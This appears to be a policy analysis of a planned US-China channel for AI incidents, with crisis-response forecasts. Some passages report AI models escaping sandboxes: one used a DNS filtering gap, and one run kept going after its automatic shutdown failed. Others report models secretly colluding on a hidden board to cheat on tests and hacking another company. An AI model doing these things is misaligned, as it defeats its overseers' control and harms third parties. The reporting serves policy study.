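Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between the two governments, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026) reports. Bessent had expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start.

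Beijing had its own reasons to be interested. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society attributes some of the momentum to Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities that the American company Anthropic had released to a limited group. Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Concern then grew that American companies could build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. If Lee is right, China was the more worried side in 2026, as it was when General Li took Milley's calls.

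This time trade negotiators took charge of AI. Fudan University explains this as a practical choice, since the trade teams already had a fairly frequent and stable channel. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported on 4 September that Bessent would lead the American side. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry, evidently not counting Geneva, later said that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of these trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

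Two days before the New York meeting, CNN reported a near miss. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells the story. In the spring, during the conflict with Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report said that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless, and the military called off the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

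An AI error had nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship, and Huxiu suggests that this scare produced the incident channel, though it acknowledges that neither government has connected the two. The timing is weak evidence for a link, because Bessent had been talking about a protocol since May, and Reuters had reported the plan for September talks two weeks before CNN's story. CNN's report may still have made it easier to agree on a channel for incidents in particular, since Beijing may have learned of the near-boarding from the news.

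### One agreement in two versions

The two governments published the results of Xi's state visit to Washington on 25 and 26 September. The White House published the American text as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both this text and the Chinese government's English version.

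| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Status of the talks | Established | Agreed to establish |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

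The two versions are otherwise so similar that officials probably negotiated a single text. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing did not confirm that. When a reporter asked about the term, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China respected the American wording but kept saying "artificial intelligence". As with "very sorry" in 2001, each government can use its own term at home.

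The difference could matter if the two sides ever disagree about their obligations. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an American official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could say the model involved was not capable enough to count. Trump and Bessent, though, seem to use the word for AI in general. A bigger problem is that neither version defines an "incident".

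### Did the November exchange take place?

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these subjects. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange.

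Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had discussed super intelligence and thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not defined "minimum". He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi spoke of putting the leaders' earlier agreements into practice, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

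Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He also said in the same interview that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might cover little beyond the decision to go to war. As Udinmwen (2026) pointed out on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the pledge would work. The pledge also has little to do with notification. Humans were involved at every stage of the cargo ship episode, and the force still nearly set out on a false report.

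The leaders discussed AI in November, but by early December there seems to have been no public report of a separate session of the dialogue. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and both governments may count that meeting as the promised exchange. Officials could also have met quietly during the trade talks, as they did in New York. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

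The talks have survived some friction. On 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's, but China still came to the talks in New York. On 16 November Washington tightened access to advanced chips, and Xi still met Trump three days later. By contrast, in 2022 Beijing cut off several dialogues over one visit to Taiwan. It is a good sign that the talks have continued, but these disputes were not a hard test, because Beijing cares more about Taiwan than about chips.

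### What is not public

Officials may have settled more in private, but as of early December the public record does not show:

- whether anyone has tested the channel or used it
- which office would receive a message in either capital, and whether it has staff at night
- whether the channel carries voice, text or both
- what kind of incident a government should report, and how soon
- what a notice would contain
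- whether the other side has to acknowledge it, reply or do anything else
- whether the channel covers military systems.

In late September, a blogger's article reposted on the business site Huxiu said the channel was still a concept. Bessent was leading on the American side, but no Chinese body had clearly taken responsibility for it. The article also says the two sides still disagree over who decides that something is a serious national security threat, and that China opposes a threshold one side could set alone. This is weaker evidence than an official statement, but the reported disagreement is consistent with Bessent's silence on the threshold.

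### Three designs for a channel

Outside experts have proposed more detailed arrangements. Before the agreement, Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024) argued that a new or existing hotline should cover AI incidents. After the Beijing summit, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the think tank IAPS, suggested a way for technical staff to notify each other. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular meetings modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA).

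| | Hotline | Notification channel | Standing dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI accident that could look hostile or get out of hand | A sudden AI event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | The calendar, with a review after an incident |
| Staff | Top leaders, with operators to connect them | Diplomats, supported by AI specialists | Appointed representatives, with specialist subgroups |
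| Message | What happened, and that nobody intended it | Technical facts on a standard form | Definitions, routine information and procedures |
| Likely weakness | Beijing may not answer | Staff may have to wait for permission | Too slow for the first hours |

Ruhl draws on two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The first created their hotline in 1963. The second, in 1971, committed each side to tell the other about accidents with nuclear weapons, and also covered warnings of planned missile launches. An AI version could likewise cover planned events as well as accidents, such as a very large training run or the deployment of a new military system. In one of Ruhl's examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the PLA quickly that nobody ordered the drone's actions. In another, a third country's AI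 begins buying up assets and probing critical infrastructure, and China calls the United States.

Ruhl admits that China has ignored such lines, including during the balloon crisis, but thinks this is a reason to work harder to build a shared habit of using them. This argument is only partly convincing, because the Chinese minister seems to have chosen not to talk after the 2023 shootdown.

Elmgren and Koh propose a channel that would send notices to technical staff without first passing them through the political leadership. On the American side, the State Department would run it with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body with the closest links to the leading AI companies. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator, could run it. Both sides would also exchange routine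 messages between emergencies to keep staff in practice. Using the channel would be voluntary and would commit neither side to any action.

This design addresses the wait for permission that has delayed so many Chinese replies, but China's leaders would have to authorise technical staff in advance to tell Americans about a Chinese failure. That may make it the hardest design for Beijing to accept. The leaders appear to have given army officers on the Indian border a similar freedom to talk, but about patrols, which each side can already see.

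The proposed scope could also be hard to apply early in an incident. Elmgren and Koh would exclude openly hostile acts traced to a government, because other channels handle those. But in the first hours of an AI incident, nobody may know whether a government is responsible, so officials could waste time arguing over whether the channel applies. The rule should probably be to send the notice first and settle that question later.

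Godek and Elmgren's dialogue would agree on definitions, share information about risks and domestic rules, write the notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cyber specialists, some of them military. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones and ships. Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The MMCA has indeed lasted since 1998, but it produced results slowly, and China cancelled its meetings in 2022.

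The proposals are compatible. Officials could write the definitions and forms at regular meetings, technical staff could use them for most incidents, and leaders could keep a telephone line for the worst ones. The September agreement provides for both a dialogue and a channel, so it allows any of these designs.

### Objections, and the proponents' replies

Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as cited by EconoTimes, that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond. Without these, a government could send too many warnings or none, and a technical failure could look like an attack. Many incidents could call for a warning. According to Huxiu, the British organisation CLTR recorded 306 cases of AI systems getting out of control in July 2026 alone, or about ten a day.

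Even a single case can be hard to classify. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the incident would probably not have called for a notice under Elmgren and Koh's definition, because no urgent large-scale response was necessary, but Beijing might have seen it as an American intrusion into a government network.

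Elmgren and Koh reply that officials can adapt existing systems for classifying AI incidents, including the OECD's reporting framework, into a standard form. They would leave out slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines. Godek and Elmgren list definitions as their dialogue's first task. These answers are sensible, but the sender would still have to use much of its own judgement in applying a phrase such as "urgent large-scale response". The two governments might settle more by working through a dozen real cases together than by agreeing on a general definition.

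Both governments also want to keep their models secret. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process, with a classified benchmark, for deciding which models have dangerous hacking abilities. Asia Society says that Chinese researchers want access to the systems whose safety they are supposed to assess, which people in Washington can easily take as a request for American technology. The distillation dispute makes this suspicion worse.

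Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hold back even those. Elmgren and Koh would restrict notices to the facts of the incident, so that neither side gained an advantage. That limit should work for a message that thieves have stolen a model, but it works less well if the other country needs to know how to stop a program, because the most useful details may show how the system works or which weaknesses it exploits.

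A warning might also be a trick. A government attacking with AI would have good reason to claim that the program had escaped its control, so the other government might doubt even a true warning. In 1999, Beijing did not believe that the embassy bombing was an accident. The proposals address this problem less than the others, though some of their features would help. Routine exchanges would give each side earlier messages to compare with a new one, and a review afterwards would make lying riskier. Technical facts are also easier to check than stated intentions. Chinese engineers could check an American list of infected machines, but an accurate list would show only that the Americans knew about the attack, not that they hadn't ordered it.

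The last objection is that neither government has the right office to put at its end of the line. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap". In Washington, CAISI knows the most about testing advanced models but cannot control their release, and its agreements with companies are voluntary. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because of his previous work for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Cyber and intelligence agencies have more power but know less about how models behave. Treasury leads the talks with a small staff and little experience of AI.

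At least eight Chinese bodies have a stake in AI, from the internet regulator and the industry ministry to the PLA, but none clearly has the job of judging the risks of advanced models. The nearest equivalent to CAISI is CnAISDA, which is a network of universities and research institutes rather than a government agency. The network doesn't test models itself, though several of its members do.

Elmgren and Koh accept that neither country has a good domestic system for reporting AI incidents, but argue that AI is advancing too fast to wait for one and that a voluntary channel would take few resources to set up. They also argue that China would have less reason to demand concessions for taking part if it felt equally at risk, and there are signs that it does. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned about losing control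 of technology. Asia Society is less hopeful about speed and expects a layered set of channels to take at least one or two years to build.

### Who would answer in Beijing

The most senior Chinese official publicly involved is He Lifeng, a vice premier who oversees finance and trade negotiations with the United States. He is a member of the Politburo but not of its Standing Committee. A warning sent through his office would reach someone who deals regularly with Bessent and has a reason to protect the relationship. But he does not run the internet regulator, the security services or the PLA, and a trade official might be the first to read the message.

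The CAC would be a better host for technical notices. It reviews AI services before release and reports to a Party commission on which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a seat. Asia Society expects AI threat assessments from the CAC to reach the top leadership quickly. The Foreign Ministry has more experience dealing with foreign governments. Its arms control director, Sun Xiaobo, also coordinates its work on AI and has co-chaired AI talks with Britain. But the ministry has no technical staff of its own to judge a warning and no power over the agencies that would have to act on one.

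None of these officials could speak for the PLA, which follows AI through its own organisations. A channel under He, the CAC or the Foreign Ministry might therefore work for an accident at a Chinese company but not for one involving a military system. Elmgren and Koh would accept that limit, because they expect a civilian channel to survive political quarrels better than a military one.

The choice of host will show what Beijing wants from the channel. If the trade negotiators keep it, it may depend on the trade truce, which expires in January 2027. Asia Society suggests watching for Zeng Yi, a respected scientist who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. If he or someone like him joined the Chinese team, an American engineer with an urgent warning would be more likely to reach someone who understood it.

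## How far the three crises predict behaviour in an AI crisis

Beijing took days to hold a senior conversation with Washington in each of the three crises. The best argument for expecting an AI crisis to go differently, which is only about half right, is that delay was arguably reasonable in those cases because nothing was getting worse. The bombs had already fallen on Belgrade, the Chinese fighter had already crashed, and the balloon was harmless to the people beneath it. Chinese leaders might move faster in an AI crisis that did more damage every hour.

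### Was waiting really free?

Waiting caused problems for Beijing in all three cases. In 1999 the crowds outside the American embassy nearly got out of hand, but China's leaders could see the danger, and the police could reduce it without anyone speaking to Clinton. In 2001 holding the crew strained a relationship that Beijing needed for its Olympic bid and its entry to the WTO. In 2023 Beijing didn't explain the balloon until the day Blinken called off his visit, and he might still have gone if the explanation had come a day earlier.

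None of the three crises involved physical harm that kept growing and that talking to Washington could have stopped. An AI crisis might, but SARS suggests that even when delay is very harmful, Beijing won't respond quickly if the people who know about the problem don't report it.

The best evidence on the other side is Milley's call of October 2020. Freeman and McFarland point out that China appeared to welcome the call because it feared an attack. The argument predicts that reaction, but this is only one case.

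The better version of the argument is that Beijing responds faster when its leaders can see a danger and think talking will reduce it. In many AI incidents, they would not be able to see the danger for hours or days.

### Which features change the pattern

| Feature | The three crises | A fast AI crisis | What happens to the old pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks | Minutes or hours, sometimes after weeks of going unnoticed | Early silence persists |
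| Visible damage | Bodies, wreckage, a balloon overhead | Often nothing to see at first | Quick public blame weakens |
| Attribution | Owner soon clear, intent disputed | Owner and intent both in doubt | Blame still comes first, but takes longer |
| Private firms | None, or perhaps a contractor | A company runs the system and can switch it off | Disbelief in accidents may weaken |
| Who holds the facts | Mostly governments | The developer, if anyone | Slow and distrusted explanations persist |
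| Cost of waiting | Mainly diplomatic | Possibly physical and growing | Refusal to talk may reverse, if leaders see the cost |

China's leaders won't meet any faster in an AI crisis just because the software is faster. In 1999 and 2001, Beijing needed about half a day just to deliver a protest. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped an escaped model in under three hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Unless China's leaders authorise someone in advance to respond, Beijing's initial silence should last about as long as before and cover much more of the crisis.

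Unlike the three earlier crises, an AI incident may cause no visible damage, and its victims may not even know about it. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. In such a case, Beijing has no crowd to calm or wreckage to explain, so it has less reason to accuse anyone on the first day. This difference would disappear if an AI incident caused a blackout in a Chinese city.

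**Attribution.** It was soon clear whose aircraft had bombed the embassy and whose had hit the EP-3. With software, Chinese officials would have to establish who built the system and who was running it before they could ask whether anyone had meant it to attack. Their habit of settling blame before talking would then cause longer delays. But the leaders might also skip the investigation. In 1999 they concluded on the first morning that the strike was deliberate, and they could react the same way to a model with an American company's name on it.

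**Private firms.** There is now a public record of American AI systems misbehaving by accident, whereas in 1999 there was no similar record of the United States bombing the wrong building. The Beijing newspaper, citing the state broadcaster, described OpenAI's cases as loss-of-control accidents and did not suggest that Washington had ordered them. That is mildly encouraging, although none of those accidents had a Chinese victim.

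Companies can also be slower than governments. The OpenAI model entered the Australian health statistics service on 18 June 2026, and the company told the government 84 days later, on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the sequence. OpenAI says it discovered the access in mid-August and wanted to finish investigating before sending a detailed account. Its email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency that received it took four more days to tell Australia's signals intelligence agency, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

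Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found delays in Canberra as well. Australia is an American ally with a free press, and its officials had no quarrel with OpenAI, so some of the delay that Americans attribute to the Chinese system would probably happen anywhere.

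In an AI crisis, the developer has the logs but may not have read them. During May and June 2026, a group of OpenAI's models used a secret message board to swap ideas for cheating on tests, and staff did not notice for weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The models eventually reached the internet. Staff found that escape and cleaned up the system, but two days later the models got out again undetected and went on to hack another AI company, Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not seem to know its agents had built the board or worked together on the hack.

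If Washington had told Beijing after the first escape that the problem was over, the statement would have been honest but proved false within two days. Chinese officials who already distrusted American explanations would probably have taken the second escape as proof that Washington had lied. An early notice should therefore separate what the company has checked from what it only believes.

The harm done by waiting is the only feature of an AI crisis that could make Beijing eager to talk rather than refuse. That would happen only if someone told China's leaders that the damage was growing and they believed the Americans could help stop it. They might more readily believe the Americans could help if the model were American rather than Chinese.

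### A forecast with numbers

A base rate is how often something happened in similar past cases, and the set of cases is the reference class. Take the three crises as the reference class, and count how often there was no conversation between top leaders, ministers or very senior officers within 24 hours. That happened three times out of three. Laplace's rule estimates the chance that it will happen next time as

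(s + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of cases and s is the number in which it happened. With s = 3 and n = 3, the answer is 4/5, or 80 per cent.

The rule adds one imaginary case of each kind, so that three silences in three cases do not produce a forecast of 100 per cent. It assumes that the forecaster considers every underlying rate equally likely before looking at the cases. Under that assumption, there is a 90 per cent chance that the true rate lies between about 47 and 99 per cent, so the single figure of 80 per cent is much less certain than it looks.

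It also moves a long way when the reference class changes:

| Cases counted | No senior talk in 24 hours | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The three crises | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| Adding the answered calls of May 2008 and October 2020 | 3 of 5 | 57% |
| Adding the failed calls of August 2022 as well | 4 of 6 | 63% |
| Adding five answered calls that nobody reported | 4 of 11 | 38% |
| Only the 2020 call, when Beijing feared an attack | 0 of 1 | 33% |

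The second row is based on the assumption that both answered calls went through within a day, although nobody has published how long either took. The five unreported calls are hypothetical and show how much a fuller record could change the estimate. The definition of success matters just as much. If a formal protest counts as a reply, Beijing was late only in the balloon crisis, and one failure in three cases gives an estimated chance of failure of 2/5, or 40 per cent.

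Three chosen cases cannot show which row is right. People remember these crises partly because Beijing was slow, so the list leaves out incidents that officers settled quickly. The cases are also not independent, because the same ministries handled them with many of the same habits, and the officials of 2001 remembered 1999. Xi led China in only one of them, and Jiang in the other two. Most importantly, Laplace's rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, but an AI crisis would differ from them in almost every feature in the first table.

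A rough calculation can at least show where the uncertainty is. Suppose the chance of silence is 80 per cent when the leaders see no urgent cost in waiting, and 33 per cent when they do. If there is a one in four chance that they recognise the cost within a day, the overall chance of silence is

0.25 × 33% + 0.75 × 80% ≈ 68%

If the chance of recognition is 75 per cent, the forecast falls to 45 per cent. So the forecast depends heavily on how quickly bad news reaches senior officials in Beijing, and the number of hotlines is not a factor in it.

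In a fast AI crisis with little visible damage, there seems to be about a two-in-three chance that senior American and Chinese officials will not speak within 24 hours. If Chinese systems are plainly failing, the chance is closer to even. These estimates are judgements informed by arithmetic, and another careful reader of the same cases could reasonably differ by 15 percentage points.

### Would OpenAI's September incident have been reportable?

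On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was trying to answer a research question inside a training environment that was supposed to be closed to the internet. After failing to reach a search engine, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot.

OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and announced that it had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it could now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

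By coincidence, Bessent was in Manhattan that same Sunday proposing an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposal covered incidents that amount to national security threats. A model consulting a chatbot is not such a threat, and OpenAI itself considered the escape less serious than its earlier incidents. The escape would also not call for the "urgent, large-scale response" that Elmgren and Koh describe.

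A rule covering every escape by an advanced model would have applied to this one, but the White House seems unlikely to accept such a rule. After the summit its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Even with such a rule, Washington might not have learned of the escape in time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's obligations under Californian and European law, applies its risk assessments "in some cases" to models used only inside the company.

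There is still a case for sending a voluntary notice about an incident like this. It would have revealed little that OpenAI did not publish within a week, and Beijing would have had an honest, low-stakes American message to compare with a later, more alarming one. A small change could also have made the incident international. If a model had reached a Chinese company's servers in the same way, Chinese security staff might have seen an intrusion from an American laboratory.

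### The same incident in two countries

The table covers two versions of a worse incident. In one, an American company's agent escapes and breaks into the computers that run several Chinese ports. In the other, a Chinese company's agent does the same to American hospitals. The first three hours follow OpenAI's timings, and the later timings are based on Beijing's response times in the three crises. The table assumes that the incident channel works, though Bessent was still describing it as a plan on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

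| Time since escape | American model in Chinese ports | Chinese model in American hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | An engineer in California acknowledges an alert | An engineer in China acknowledges an alert |
| 3 hours | Staff stop the run, but programs it left in the ports keep working | Staff stop the run, and managers argue about whether to tell the regulator |
| 6 hours | The company has told Washington, which sends a notice. The ports think they have a technical fault | Hospitals lose access to records, and a security firm traces the traffic to China |
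| 12 hours | Beijing protests if the news is out, and otherwise says nothing | Washington asks a Chinese diplomat, who has not heard about it |
| 24 hours | Chinese engineers may be using the American technical details, but no minister has called | The Foreign Ministry is still checking the facts |
| 38 hours | The leaders are settling on a position | Beijing says a civilian system malfunctioned and perhaps expresses regret |
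| 3 days | Beijing demands an apology, the full logs and punishment for those responsible | Washington has imposed sanctions, and Beijing accuses it of overreacting |

Six hours is generous for the American company, given how long Australia waited. The time difference could also make things worse. If the escape began at noon on a Sunday in San Francisco, it would be 3 a.m. on Monday in Beijing.

The two versions differ most in how much Washington needs an answer from Beijing. In the American version, the company can stop the source, and the government can send Beijing a list of affected machines with instructions for cleaning them. Most of the benefit would come from a Chinese duty officer passing that message to the right engineers, even without replying to Washington.

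In the Chinese version, the people who can stop the agent or explain its behaviour are in China. If the managers hesitate at the third hour, as the balloon's operators may have done, and leave the agent running, Washington could block traffic and disconnect hospitals, but it could stop the agent at its source only by attacking computers in China. Beijing might count that as the first use of force. At twelve hours the American president would be deciding whether to attack without knowing whether Chinese officials were hiding something, still checking, or asleep. Chinese silence, which was only an irritation in 2001, could therefore lead directly to an attack.

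Both versions also assume that stopping the run ends most of the danger. If the agent has copied itself to computers in other countries, neither company can end the danger alone, and the two governments need each other about equally. A call is most valuable to Beijing in this situation, but officials may also take longest to understand it.

### What the scenarios assume about Beijing

Published scenarios of AI crises contain little about how long China would take to respond. In *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, China steals an advanced American model, Washington retaliates with cyberattacks on the leading Chinese developer, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. The story advances about a month at a time, so it doesn't show who called whom on the first night. Later, AI systems do much of the negotiating, which removes the slow human committee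 that shaped the three real crises.

The paper draws on tabletop exercises in which a participant plays China. The players seem to have come mostly from Western AI and policy circles, so their moves are much better evidence of what such people expect from Beijing than of what Beijing would do. The players also have to talk to each other, because an afternoon-long exercise would stall if the person playing China refused calls for six days.

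*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, depends more heavily on an assumption about behaviour. They expect a state that sees a rival making a dangerous bid for AI dominance to sabotage the project, starting with covert methods and possibly going as far as strikes on data centres. They argue that fear of sabotage should deter such bids, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

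Stable deterrence of this kind would need each side to tell an accident from sabotage, probably fast. China's leaders did not manage to tell an accident from a deliberate attack after the 1999 embassy bombing. The two countries may also rank cyberattacks differently. The paper treats cyber sabotage as a comparatively restrained step, well before physical strikes, while the Chinese military textbook puts attacks on information systems sixth in its list of eight escalating signals. American officials could therefore intend a cyberattack as a limited warning, and Chinese officers would take it as preparation for war.

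The American research organisation RAND runs the Day After AGI exercises, in which players act as senior national security officials advising the American president. One scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with damaging cyberattacks of unclear origin. The exercises can show how American officials would cope with uncertainty, but they are not designed to test how Chinese leaders would respond, because the organisers decide most of China's actions.

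Ruhl makes the most optimistic assumption. In his example of a third country's runaway AI, Beijing makes the hotline call itself, when the two governments have perhaps only minutes to act. China did request a call in December 2020, so the idea is not absurd, but that call took eight days to arrange. In Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, Isaac Kardon calls it "a heroic assumption" that the PLA would answer in a crisis at all. Given the October 2020 call, his view is a little too pessimistic.

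There seems to be no public account of Americans and Chinese working through a simulated fast AI incident together. The Quincy Institute's simulations come closest, because they had Chinese participants, but they concerned conventional crises. A good exercise would give the Chinese team only what a ministry might know six hours into the incident and let the team refuse to answer.

### Predictions that could turn out wrong

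The percentages below are rough judgements that draw on the cases and the calculation above.

| If this happens | Expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An American model damages Chinese systems and the news becomes public | A formal Chinese protest within a day (80%) | Beijing withholds blame for three days while its engineers study the evidence |
| A Chinese model damages American systems | No Chinese explanation of the cause within a day (75%) | Beijing warns Washington first, or shares useful logs within hours |
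| China's leaders know that damage in China is growing and that Washington can help | A minister or senior officer takes a call within a day (60%) | Beijing refuses every senior call while its own systems fail |
| Both governments keep the incident secret | A quiet exchange below ministerial level before any public accusation (60%) | Beijing publicises the incident itself before asking for facts |
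| Washington retaliates before Beijing has explained | No call between defence ministers for at least a month (75%) | The two ministers speak within days of the retaliation |

The third prediction matters most because it tests whether Beijing responds faster when waiting is harmful. It is also the easiest to explain away if it fails, because someone could say after any silence that the leaders must not have known how bad things were. A fair test therefore needs outside signs that they did know, such as an emergency meeting of the top leaders or a national order to disconnect infected computers. If those signs appeared and Beijing still refused to talk, the view that harm from waiting speeds up its response would be much weaker, and the view that it uses silence as pressure would look stronger.

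The second prediction could prove too pessimistic, because the balloon incident may be a poor guide to commercial accidents. Chinese companies may learn from OpenAI's embarrassment in Australia and report problems early, and a regulator with no military secret to protect may pass the reports on.

The two governments could gather some evidence before any crisis by sending an unannounced test message at 3 a.m. Beijing time and timing the acknowledgement. A reply within minutes would show that someone had permission to answer and knew which engineer to wake, though not that Xi would take a call. If such tests became routine, the estimate of early silence should fall, at least for technical messages. If Beijing would not agree even to a test, the 80 per cent figure would look more reasonable.
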